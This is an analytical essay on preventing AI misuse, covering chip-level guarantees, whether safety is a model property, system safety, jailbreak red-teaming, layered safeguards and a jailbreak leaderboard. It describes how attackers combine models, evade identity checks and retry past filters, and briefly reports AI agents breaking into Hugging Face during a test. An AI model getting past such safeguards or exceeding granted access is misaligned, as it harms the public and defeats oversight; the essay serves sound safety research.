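A terrorist could avoid formal guarantees by getting enough hardware that does not check proofs. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimate how long chips with built-in guarantees would take to replace older ones in frontier AI development. They allow one to four years to change the designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the previous generation to become uncompetitive. If manufacturers started at the end of 2026, the replacement would finish between 2030 and 2034. Adding parts to existing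 chips would be quicker but easier to undo.

Even then, the old chips would still exist. They would be too slow to train the best new models, but running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. Petrie and colleagues accept that motivated people will always find some unprotected hardware, and expect intelligence agencies to keep looking for terrorists.

The new chips would also have to resist tampering by their owners. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that designers should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, as in international nuclear inspections, rather than hardware that prevents it. This makes sense for treaties, because a government caught tampering has to answer to the others. But it is not enough to stop the bioterrorist, who may not care what inspectors find afterwards. For that, the device has to disable itself before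 he gets round the rules, which Petrie and Aarne require for any guarantee about future use. However, Tegmark and Omohundro note that an attacker could deliberately trigger this self-destruction to disable other people's machines.

They also say that the standards must be global. A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, which helps, but a state with its own factories could leave an agreement by making unprotected chips again. Petrie and colleagues use a simple model to ask when states would stay in. They find that an agreement is stable if three conditions hold:

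- Cheating gives a state at most a 75% chance of winning the race for dominance.
- The states believe that AI development without coordination carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe.
- Victory is worth less than about 1.5 times as much to them as the existing balance of power.

By a rough calculation, a state at these limits gains almost nothing by cheating. If the existing balance is worth 1, and both defeat and catastrophe are worth 0, cheating is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01. The model describes governments that want to avoid a catastrophe, so it doesn't help with a group that wants to cause one.

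### Who changes the rules?

Somebody has to write the contracts and revise them as science advances. Tegmark and Omohundro rely on meta-contracts to limit the power of whoever does this. Petrie and colleagues examined a similar idea, permanent limits on what future updates may contain, and concluded that early devices most likely could not support it. Engineers would need a formal language precise enough to define a "backdoor" and a bottom layer of software that nobody could ever change, so it would have to be right the first time. Even if this were possible, Petrie and colleagues see little guarantee that the people who set the rules would restrict themselves.

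Tegmark and Omohundro suggest, among other things, a kill switch in which AI chips need a steady supply of digital tokens that soon expire. Whoever issues the tokens could shut down every system that depends on them, so it matters a great deal who that is. This power might stop an AI system that had escaped control, but a would-be dictator could seize it by capturing a single office. The bad principal problem would return, with the token issuer as the principal.

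Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global regime of this kind has "significant potential for abuse". They suggest requiring several major states to approve every rule. Alternatively, the devices could only verify claims, without enforcing rules, so nobody could switch off another country's chips. This is politically safer, but it gives up the enforcement that was supposed to stop the terrorist.

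Tegmark and Omohundro also acknowledge that no amount of technical safety work will be enough if the first company to build superintelligence can capture its national government.

### Hardware and law at the end of 2026

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. Ansari's April 2026 survey suggests this was optimistic. It rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use, and lists built-in metering of a chip's computation among those that still need research and development. Ansari cites an earlier assessment that found no functional prototypes. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power from outside the chip, but it does much less than check what a program does.

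Space on the chip is not the main obstacle. One design would spread 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. A guarantee processor that handles all the chip's traffic could be a bigger problem, and Ansari says that published work has not yet addressed how much it would slow the chip down.

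Security features on existing hardware can already protect a model's weights without special governance chips, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), but full governance by the chip itself is not yet available for most hardware.

US lawmakers have focused on a simpler matter, where chips are located. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. The Semiconductor Industry Association called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster said that Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him it could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not respond to requests for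 comment.

Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed sources, that congressional leaders had agreed by December 2026 to attach the bill to the annual defence package. Congress had not yet passed the package.

The bill would require much less than provably compliant hardware. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a committee version that would give the government up to a year to require a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion, and periodic inspections would meet that requirement. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that owners could hide the evidence unless inspectors arrived at random or on very short notice. Even with better inspections, the law would help the government locate chips but would not require them to check any program.

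### Has the proposal joined the deployment view?

Tegmark and Omohundro can fairly claim to have answered one objection to the design view, that a proof offers no protection against a designer who doesn't want one. Under their scheme, no compliant machine would run a program without a proof, so that designer would need one anyway.

But this protection comes from the kinds of safeguards that the deployment view favours. A chip that rejects unapproved programs is a form of access control, and a synthesiser that rejects dangerous sequences is a downstream defence. If engineers removed the proofs but kept the checks, using well-tested software to compare each sequence with a list, much of the protection would remain. Without the checks, the malicious designer could again do as he liked, even if the proofs were still in place. The proofs mainly make the checks more reliable, so by this test the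 proposal fits the deployment view better than the design view.

Tegmark and Omohundro might accept this conclusion. They write that safety has to be part of both AI systems and the physical, digital and social infrastructure around them. They also compare their scheme to drug regulation, where a company must satisfy government experts before selling a medicine. The comparison also applies to misuse, although they don't make that point. Approval shows that a drug is acceptable for a stated use, but it doesn't stop anyone from poisoning someone with it. Societies rely on prescriptions, pharmacists and the police to prevent that.

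A provable contract could include some of this context. It might require a signature from a licensed laboratory before a synthesiser makes anything on the list, which would block unlicensed users while letting vaccine researchers work. The machine could prove that the signature was genuine but not that the scientist who signed was honest, so whoever issues the licence would have to judge the scientist's honesty.

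Moving the proof into infrastructure also does not solve the design view's oldest problem, because the contracts are specifications and people can get them wrong. A gap in a global contract would be present in every synthesiser at once, whereas a gap in one company's specification affects that company's customers.

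## Is safety a property of the model or of the setting in which it is used?

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor criticise the assumption that safety is a feature of the model, which a developer can build in and test before release. They consider this assumption so common in AI research that hardly anyone states it. They think it explains why companies spend so much on red-teaming, and why policymakers look for an amount of training computation above which a model becomes dangerous. They expect only limited results from these efforts because, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing how people will use it. They argue that a model usually cannot detect why someone wants its output, just as a chip cannot detect why someone wants the result of a computation.

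### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. In their own small tests, they found that language models could use public information to write persuasive phishing emails aimed at particular people. But the text of such an email is harmless. It might remind the reader of an urgent deadline and ask them to open a document. The danger is in the document, which the model never receives, so a developer could stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

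The general argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether an output does harm usually depends on who asked for it and what they do with it.
2. The model often lacks this information, and a malicious user can withhold it.
3. If two requests look exactly the same to the model, it cannot help one user and reliably refuse the other.
4. Helping both allows the misuse, while refusing both usually costs honest users too much.
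5. The main defences against misuse therefore have to be outside the model.

The third premise is a matter of logic, but the others are factual claims that can be true of one kind of request and false of another. None of the premises concerns jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training. A criminal who wants a persuasive email does not need a jailbreak, and Narayanan and Kapoor thought in 2024 that developers might be able to fix jailbreaks.

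They make the same point about disinformation. Even if a model refused to write anything false, a propagandist could ask it for accurate summaries of news stories and add a misleading context himself. This would still be worth doing, because in research they cite, true but misleading posts contributed 50 times as much to vaccine hesitancy as false ones.

They accept a few exceptions, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used, and copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They originally included intimate images of people who had not consented, until a reader pointed out that a model can't detect whether someone consented. They now call such images an excellent example of their rule, but still think it worthwhile for developers to block all nude images.

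| Request | Does the request show that it is harmful? | Cost of refusing everyone |
|---|---|---|
| A persuasive email | No | Very high |
| An essay that may be homework | No | High |
| An intimate image of an adult | No, because consent is unknown | Low enough for many developers to accept |
| Child sexual abuse material | Yes | None |

The third row shows how much the argument depends on its fourth premise. The model lacks the context, as it does with phishing, yet a safeguard in the model still makes sense because refusing everyone does relatively little harm to honest users. The argument therefore leaves open that safety is sometimes a property of the model, but it shows that developers have to compare the harm a refusal would prevent with the honest uses it would block, and that for many everyday requests the blocked uses outweigh the prevented harm.

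### Can developers supply the missing context?

Narayanan and Kapoor developed the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By then they were more pessimistic about training models to refuse misuse, calling its weakness inherent and unlikely to be fixable. They still valued such training for reducing biased or harmful outputs and hindering casual wrongdoers.

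One response to the second premise is to give the model more information. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a model would need extensive access to users' personal data to judge their intentions. Such access would violate the security principle of least privilege, under which each part of a system gets only the access it needs, and would create a new target for data thieves.

This objection is weaker when a little context is enough to judge a request. Wybitul (2025) accepts that the same question can be harmless from one person and dangerous from another, and proposes verifying users to supply that context. A company could confirm that someone works at a licensed laboratory without reading their emails. This answers one of Narayanan and Kapoor's premises but still supports their conclusion, because the model would depend on an identity check that somebody else carries out.

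A model may also receive more context than their examples suggest. They describe a phishing attack as a series of tasks, from collecting public information about employees to using stolen passwords, and claim that none of the tasks is malicious in itself. That is hard to accept for using stolen passwords. A model that only writes the email has little context, but an AI agent that carries out the whole attack also handles the stolen passwords. As companies sell agents that perform longer tasks, the second premise will be false more often, at least for users who delegate the whole attack to an agent.

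Narayanan and Kapoor still see value in testing models. They want red teams to find out what new things a model lets attackers do, so that defenders have time to prepare, rather than ask whether it could be misused, since any model could be. They would give this work to outsiders because a developer that builds a powerful hacking system as a test might discover a danger it cannot remove, and would then have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a tool for attackers.

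### Judging requests and judging accounts

The fourth premise is about the downsides of filtering, which can be large even when a filter seems accurate. Suppose a model receives a million requests, of which 100 are malicious, and a filter catches 95% of the malicious requests but wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones. It blocks 95 malicious requests and 9,999 innocent ones, so fewer than 1% of the requests it blocks are malicious.

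The result is so lopsided because malicious requests are rare. If engineers reduced the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01%, the filter would block about 100 innocent requests, roughly as many as the malicious ones it blocks. Whether the original 9,999 mistaken refusals are too many depends on what the filter prevents. A company might accept that many to stop 95 attempts to make a biological weapon, but not to stop 95 students from cheating.

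This filter is 95 times more likely to flag a malicious request than an innocent one, an advantage that a phishing filter inside the model might lack. If phishing emails and ordinary emails look the same to the model, any filter that blocks 95% of phishing emails will also block 95% of ordinary ones. To stop the same 95 malicious requests, it would block 949,905 innocent ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor think it is far easier to judge accounts than single requests. An account may have made hundreds of requests, so an analyst has much more evidence. The analyst may also be able to trace an actual attack, such as a disinformation campaign that used text from the model, back to the account.

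The benefit of extra evidence is easy to calculate. Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, so the odds are 1 to 9,999. An analyst looks for ten warning signs, each three times likelier to appear on an attacker's account than on an innocent one. By Bayes' rule, each sign that appears multiplies the odds by three, provided that the signs are independent. If all ten appear:

**odds of malice = (1 / 9,999) × 3¹⁰ = 59,049 / 9,999 ≈ 5.9**

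Odds of 5.9 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 86%. A single sign would have raised the probability from 0.01% to only 0.03%, but ten weak signs together are a good reason to investigate.

The calculation fails if the signs are not independent. A vaccine researcher might ask about a dangerous virus, upload papers about it and work late at night before a deadline. An analyst could count these as three warning signs, but all three come from the researcher's job. If all ten signs reflect a single fact, they multiply the odds by three only once, and the true probability is 0.03%. If they amount to five independent signs, it is about 2.4%. An analyst who wrongly assumed independence would report 86% in both cases and might suspend an innocent person's account. The analyst also has to count the signs that do not appear, because each one lowers the odds.

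Even when a company judges an account correctly, it often does so after the harm is done. A late judgement is acceptable for phishing, where a criminal repeats the same crime many times and the company can stop him after the first few, but it is less useful against someone who needs to succeed only once. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2024 that developers published too little for outsiders to know how well their monitoring worked.

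### Combinations of safe models

Arguments that consider only one model and one request leave out people who use several models. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) paired capable models that refused harmful requests with weaker models that accepted them but often lacked the skill to carry them out.

In one experiment, researchers measured how often two models produced working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus alone never did so, Llama 2 70B alone did so in about 3% of attempts, and the two together did so in 43%. Everything Claude contributed was harmless in itself, so its safeguards had not failed.

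The benefit of combining models varied. Mixtral 8x7B, a weaker model that already succeeded in 25% of attempts alone, reached only 31% in its best pairing. Another AI model judged the results, because expert reviewers would have cost too much. The rates are also out of date, since developers have replaced all of these models with more capable ones. But in most pairings, success rose as either model improved, so Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt expected the problem to grow.

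The weaker model counts as safe here only because it is incompetent, and the stronger one because it refuses. When the two are combined, neither the incompetence nor the refusals prevent misuse. A developer could correctly prove that its model never produces a malicious output, and the model could still supply the skill that someone else's model lacked.

A safety assessment can therefore become outdated even if the model hasn't changed, because another company has released something that can be combined with it. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt recommend that developers test models together and keep testing for as long as a model is in use. This is a serious problem for any certificate that a regulator awards only once, before release.

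### The Ariane 5 rocket and system safety

Long before language models, engineers found that sound parts could combine into an unsafe system. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has studied accidents in complex machines for decades. Her field, system safety, began with aerospace engineers in the 1950s. Its central principle is that safety is a property of the whole system, not of its components.

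In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson contrasts this with the traditional belief that accidents happen when a part fails, so engineers can prevent them by making parts more reliable or adding backups. She thinks this approach worked for fairly simple electromechanical machines but does not work for systems that combine software, people and organisations.

The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in June 1996, shows how safety can depend on the setting in which software is used. Leveson explains in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* that the rocket's guidance software came from the earlier Ariane 4 and included a function the new rocket did not need. About 30 seconds after lift-off, that function received a value it was not designed to handle. The designers had specified that a guidance computer should shut down after such an error so that a backup could take over, which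 makes sense if the cause is a random hardware fault. But the backup received the same value and shut down too. The rocket lost its guidance, veered off course and exploded.

Both computers did exactly what their designers had specified. Adding more computers of the same kind would not have helped, because the same cause would have made them all fail together.

A supporter of formal guarantees can reply that the specification was at fault, and Leveson agrees that specification errors contributed. The design would have violated a rule for the whole rocket, such as "never lose guidance during ascent", and a verifier with an accurate model of the flight could have found the problem before launch. Dalrymple and colleagues also prefer rules for a whole car to rules for its parts. So Leveson's principle is an objection to proofs about components, not to proof in general.

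However, her idea of a system includes managers, budgets and habits, which are much harder to put into a world model. In 1999 a US military satellite ended up in a useless orbit because an engineer had entered a wrong number in the launch vehicle's software. Other engineers noticed and reported problems at the launch site, but nobody seems to have taken the reports seriously. The programme office had earlier halved its support for monitoring software development and testing because the software was supposedly mature. A proof might have exposed the wrong number, but it would not have made managers respond to the engineers' warnings.

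### Leveson's principle applied to AI

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) applies Leveson's lessons to AI, including that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. An unreliable model can be safe if other measures catch its mistakes, and a reliable one can do harm in the wrong setting.

Dobbe gives the example of software that predicts where crime will happen. Its developers might remove every measurable bias from its predictions. But officers who already make more arrests in certain neighbourhoods may continue to do so, and a later version of the software would then learn from those arrests. The developers would have to examine police practice as well as the model to notice this.

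Another of Dobbe's examples is a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, when a Tesla on "Autopilot" drove into a truck crossing the road. US investigators found that Tesla had not designed the system to recognise a truck crossing its path. They also blamed a design that let drivers ignore the road for long periods, contrary to Tesla's own instructions. Dobbe concludes that the company should either enable the system to detect such trucks or restrict it to roads where missing one cannot cause a crash.

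This case also shows that designers often choose part of the setting in which people use their products. Tesla could not control each driver's attention, but it could decide how long a driver could be inattentive before the car responded.

Terren (2025), in *Beyond Safe Models*, extends the argument to institutions with bad incentives, though his two examples don't support it equally well. One is a hiring tool that ranked candidates from women's colleges lower. Terren says the cause was not a technical failure, because the tool had learned its bias from past decisions. But the bias was still in the model, so better training might have removed it. The other is software that recommends social media posts, which increases engagement as the platform intends and spreads misinformation in doing so. Here the model works and the trouble comes from what the company wants it to do, so the problem lies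 as much in the designer's intentions as in the setting.

Dobbe goes further in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), calling "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. A system-safety analysis starts with a particular use and the losses that could result from it. A general-purpose model has no particular use, so there is nothing definite to analyse. This is a good reason to distrust any claim that such a model is safe everywhere. The model still matters, though, because a fault in it will appear in every setting that relies on it.

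### The case for safeguards in the model

Cullen O'Keefe replied to Narayanan and Kapoor two months after their essay, in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He agrees with a number of their points but objects to their blanket claim. He thinks some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or setting, and that deciding where each one belongs takes skill.

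Narayanan and Kapoor already allow exceptions, so the practical disagreement is about how many there are. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe measures that could add more. They distinguish alignment, which depends on context and people's preferences, from "capability control", which sets hard limits on what a model may do even when someone tries to get round them. Developers can apply such limits to the training data, the model's internal workings, or its inputs, outputs and actions after release.

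Limits on training data avoid the second premise of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because there is no need to determine who is asking if the model never learned how to do something dangerous. The fourth premise still applies, because honest researchers lose access to the same knowledge. Removing a capability therefore works best where few people have a good use for it, as does refusing all requests for it.

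Developers already combine the two approaches. In 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and described the model as too dangerous to release publicly, largely because of its hacking abilities. Two months later, according to Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, the company released Fable, a version of Mythos with added guardrails. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because closely related models can be acceptable or unacceptable depending on the safeguards around them. It also supports O'Keefe, because the developer added the guardrails before any customer used Fable.

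### Harm before deployment

A more fundamental objection is that the argument assumes a malicious user, when an AI system with harmful aims of its own would not need one. In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, an article for the research group AI Impacts, Korzekwa (2023) criticises policies that treat AI like an ordinary product, which a company develops, evaluates and then releases. A faulty brake line does not endanger the public until the car is on a public road, but Korzekwa argues that advanced AI could do serious harm while its developer is still building or testing it.

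He gives two reasons: an AI might seek influence outside its test environment and be hard for its developers to contain, and tests may not reveal the danger. In a computer simulation of evolution, for example, a researcher tried to remove digital organisms that had mutated to reproduce faster, by measuring each mutant in a separate test environment. The organisms evolved to recognise that environment and stopped reproducing there, so the test failed even though none of them intended to deceive anyone.

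OpenAI's agents later did harm of this kind when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. Nobody showed that the agents had lasting aims of their own, so the incident confirms only part of Korzekwa's argument. But it does show that defences which begin when a product reaches customers can be too late.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the main protection against misaligned AI also lies outside the model, in measures such as better cybersecurity and stronger infrastructure. They regard a catastrophe from misalignment as speculative, partly because they think an organisation would not let a system make important decisions until it had proved reliable in less important ones. The Hugging Face incident weakens this argument, because the agents obtained access that nobody had meant to give them.

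Critics also doubt that outside controls would be enough for much more capable systems. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea that people can rely on controlling an AI without aligning it. If an AI could defeat the controls, safety would depend on what it was trying to do, which is clearly a property of the model.

The incidents of 2026 leave that question open. Better isolation would probably have prevented them, which is consistent with the idea that safety depends on a system's setting. But the setting in this case was the developer's own laboratory, so the incidents count against the idea that danger begins with deployment.

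### Do the hard steps of bioterrorism lie outside the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about biological weapons are the easiest to test. They wrote in 2024 that information on making pathogens was readily available online. They thought the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing cells in a laboratory without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. If so, AI could help a terrorist only a little, and society should focus its defences on those physical steps.

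In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. They randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

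| Result | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference on the core tasks could easily be due to chance. In a later pooled analysis, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed, with higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

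AI was most useful to participants for step-by-step instructions and less useful for exact genetic sequences, which the models often got wrong. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if beginners learn manual skills better by watching someone than by reading.

The results support the view that laboratory work is hard, since more than 90% of participants failed the core tasks in a fully equipped laboratory. But growing cells, one of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples of a hard step, was not especially hard, since more than half of the beginners managed it without AI. The trial also could not test their claim about obtaining materials, because the researchers supplied both the materials and the laboratory. A terrorist would have to find both, and nobody in the trial asked an AI for help with that.

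The trial could also have missed a substantial effect. Its designers expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. So few participants succeeded that a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

A second experiment casts doubt on the claim that the information was already easy to get. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the most demanding. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The internet may contain the answers, but beginners evidently struggle to find them or put them together. Together, the two studies suggest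 that AI makes up for a lack of knowledge much more than for a lack of manual skill.

Both results concern beginners, and the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. This is a developer's assessment of its own product, not a controlled trial, but it covers a much more capable model and a different kind of user.

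The difference in users matters more for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. A well-resourced group may already have the laboratory, materials and trained staff, so the physical steps that defeat beginners would not stop it. It may still lack specialist knowledge, which a model can provide. Screening DNA orders would still be worthwhile, but it would do little against a group that could make its own DNA. In their 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan still rely mostly on such downstream measures. However, they accept that attackers aren't held back by the slow pace at which organisations adopt new technology, and that restricting access to advanced AI might help in the short term.

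## How well do access controls and monitoring prevent misuse?

A company that runs a model on its own servers can choose its customers, read their requests, withhold answers and close accounts. It loses these powers once it hands over the model's weights. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) based a general approach to releasing AI on this difference, arguing that developers should let people use a system without giving them enough information to copy or alter it.

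At the time, researchers mostly debated which parts of their work to publish. Shevlane thought withholding information was a crude way to prevent misuse, because a user who knows too little can't use the technology at all, and one who knows enough can use it for anything. Microsoft researchers, for example, worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published it without the last piece of code it needed to produce any text. Users couldn't use it until they found replacement code online, and then they could use it without restriction. Developers also can't control who gets published information or take it back.

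But a developer can also let people use a model on certain conditions, without giving them the file. Some of the conditions Shevlane describes are use controls, which govern who may use the system and for what. For example, a developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data or turn away customers who want a diagnostic tool. Other conditions restrict modification and reproduction, so that users can't escape the use controls by retraining the model or building their own version. OpenAI's GPT-3, which customers could reach only over the internet, was an early example of this approach. OpenAI classed some uses as generally safe, such as picking out keywords, and forbade others, such as spam. It judged the rest case by case, and it could cut off customers who broke the rules.

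### From staged release to bans

Companies now use several controls to keep users from getting dangerous answers. The first is staged release, in which a developer gives a model to a few users, or offers a weaker version, and widens access as it learns more. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, publishing the smaller versions first because it thought they would write less convincing fake news. Shevlane objects that size is an imprecise control, since a smaller model is worse at nearly everything. He doesn't count GPT-2 as structured access, because OpenAI gave away the weights at each stage. A company that keeps the weights can go back a stage if it has made a mistake.

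Identity checks help AI companies decide who gets access. They call this "know your customer", a phrase borrowed from banks. A trusted-user programme gives vetted organisations capabilities that the public doesn't get.

Refusal training is meant to make the model itself decline harmful requests from users who have an account. Filters are separate from the model, and are usually smaller AI systems that check the request before the model answers it, or the answer before the user sees it. Checking both is useful because an innocent-looking request can lead to a plainly dangerous answer.

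To monitor accounts, a company must keep records of each customer's requests so that it can assess them together. Anthropic keeps data from Claude Fable 5 customers for 30 days so that it can investigate attacks on the safeguards, and admits that this hurts its relations with customers.

The last step is to ban the user and, in serious cases, tell the police. How well a ban works depends on how hard the identity check makes it for the user to open another account.

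### Adding up the layers

Suppose 10% of attackers get past a company's identity check, 20% get past the model's refusal training and 5% get past the filters. If the three failures are independent, the share who get past everything is

**0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1%.**

But the same people may be good at getting past all three layers. The share who pass every layer can't exceed the share who pass the hardest one, so it could be as high as 5%, 50 times as many. Testing each layer on its own would give the same three pass rates in both cases, so the company couldn't tell from those tests which case it is in.

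The truth may lie between the two extremes. Suppose 4% of attackers are experts who pass every layer, and the rest pass each layer independently, at rates that keep the overall pass rates at 10%, 20% and 5%.

| Assumption about attackers | Share who pass all three layers |
|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 0.1% |
| 4% are experts who always pass, and the others fail independently | About 4% |
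| Everyone who passes the hardest layer passes the others too | 5% |

In the middle case, the layers of access controls and monitoring stop nearly all amateurs but no experts. A company would need to test all the layers together against skilled people to discover this.

Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the company permanently bans that person after ten attempts, the chance is about 1%. Monitoring and bans can therefore greatly reduce misuse even if they never block an answer, because they limit how many attempts an attacker can make.

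### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical company whose AI assistant, without safeguards, would be a real help to someone planning large-scale harm. The company has to show that, with safeguards, the assistant adds less expected harm than a chosen limit, measured for example in deaths per year.

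The attacker in this case works alone, with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An "attempt" means spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by one route.

Experts first write a set of requests that a novice trying to misuse the assistant would need answered. A red team then tries to get those answers from the assistant with its safeguards in place, and the company records how many each member has obtained after each hour of work. The red team has to be better at this than the novices, so that the test overestimates the risk rather than underestimating it. Clymer and colleagues want the team to be people who have defeated safeguards before, own no shares in the company, and are paid large sums for success.

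When the company catches a red team member, it tells him that he would have lost his account and adds the time it would take to get a new one, because actually banning him would waste time. A second team measures how long getting a new account takes by trying to get around the identity checks, and experts estimate the effect of illegal methods that the team can't use.

The next step converts hours into harm. For any version of the assistant,

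**expected harm per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,**

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t. Safeguards change p(t). If the red team needed 90 days to get a certain set of answers out of the assistant, the novice reaches the same chance of success 90 days later than he would have without safeguards. Some novices will have given up by then. The company subtracts the harm that would have happened if nobody had released the assistant, and what remains is the assistant's contribution.

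Suppose, for illustration, that 20 people a year make an attempt. Without safeguards, the work takes 60 days and half of them finish. One in ten of those who finish succeeds, so there is one success a year. With safeguards, the work takes 150 days and only one person in 20 finishes. At the same success rate, that gives an average of 0.1 successes a year. If there would have been 0.05 a year without any assistant, the safeguards have cut the assistant's contribution from 0.95 successes a year to 0.05.

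The figure of 90 extra days comes from the red team, but the result also depends on how many people would keep going for 150 days, which no red team can measure. If it were one in five instead of one in 20, the assistant would contribute 0.35 successes a year, seven times as many, with the same red-team results. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but still think it is generally better than having no model. That seems right, since a company that releases an assistant is making some guess about these numbers even if it doesn't write them down.

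### The one-month rule

Safeguards can become less effective after release because far more people are then looking for ways around them. The company that Clymer and colleagues describe keeps its red team working while the assistant is in use. The team searches social media and black markets for new jailbreaks, just as a novice would. If the forecast risk is approaching the limit, the company has one month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

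They chose a month arbitrarily but describe how to check whether it is short enough. In their simulation, a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests, suddenly defeated every safeguard. The risk took another three months to pass the limit, because novices still needed time to carry out their plans.

This reasoning fails if an attacker can do great damage within days or with a few requests. Clymer and colleagues leave the question of fast-moving threats open. Their case also leaves out professionals and governments, and it assumes that nobody outside the company is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards.

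### Four models under the same attacks

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, compared the safeguards of four leading models in July 2026. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), it tried 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques on each model, and another 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five fields, which ranged from biology to hacking.

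| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's combinations worked on Grok 4.5, which was not reliably safer than the older Grok 4.3. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four fields.

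The costs assume the attacker has FAR.AI's own software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. Timm and colleagues also didn't check whether the answers were accurate or would have helped anyone. Their automatic grader missed about 24% of the successful attacks in a hand-checked sample, so the counts for the two weaker models may be too low.

If none of 1,000 random attempts works, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, and Timm and colleagues put the number of possible combinations at more than 100 million. The cost for the two stronger models is therefore a lower limit, and it is less than half of what Clymer and colleagues' novice has to spend. FAR.AI's own announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), warns that a model with no universal jailbreak in these tests is "not certified secure".

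### What the AI Security Institute found

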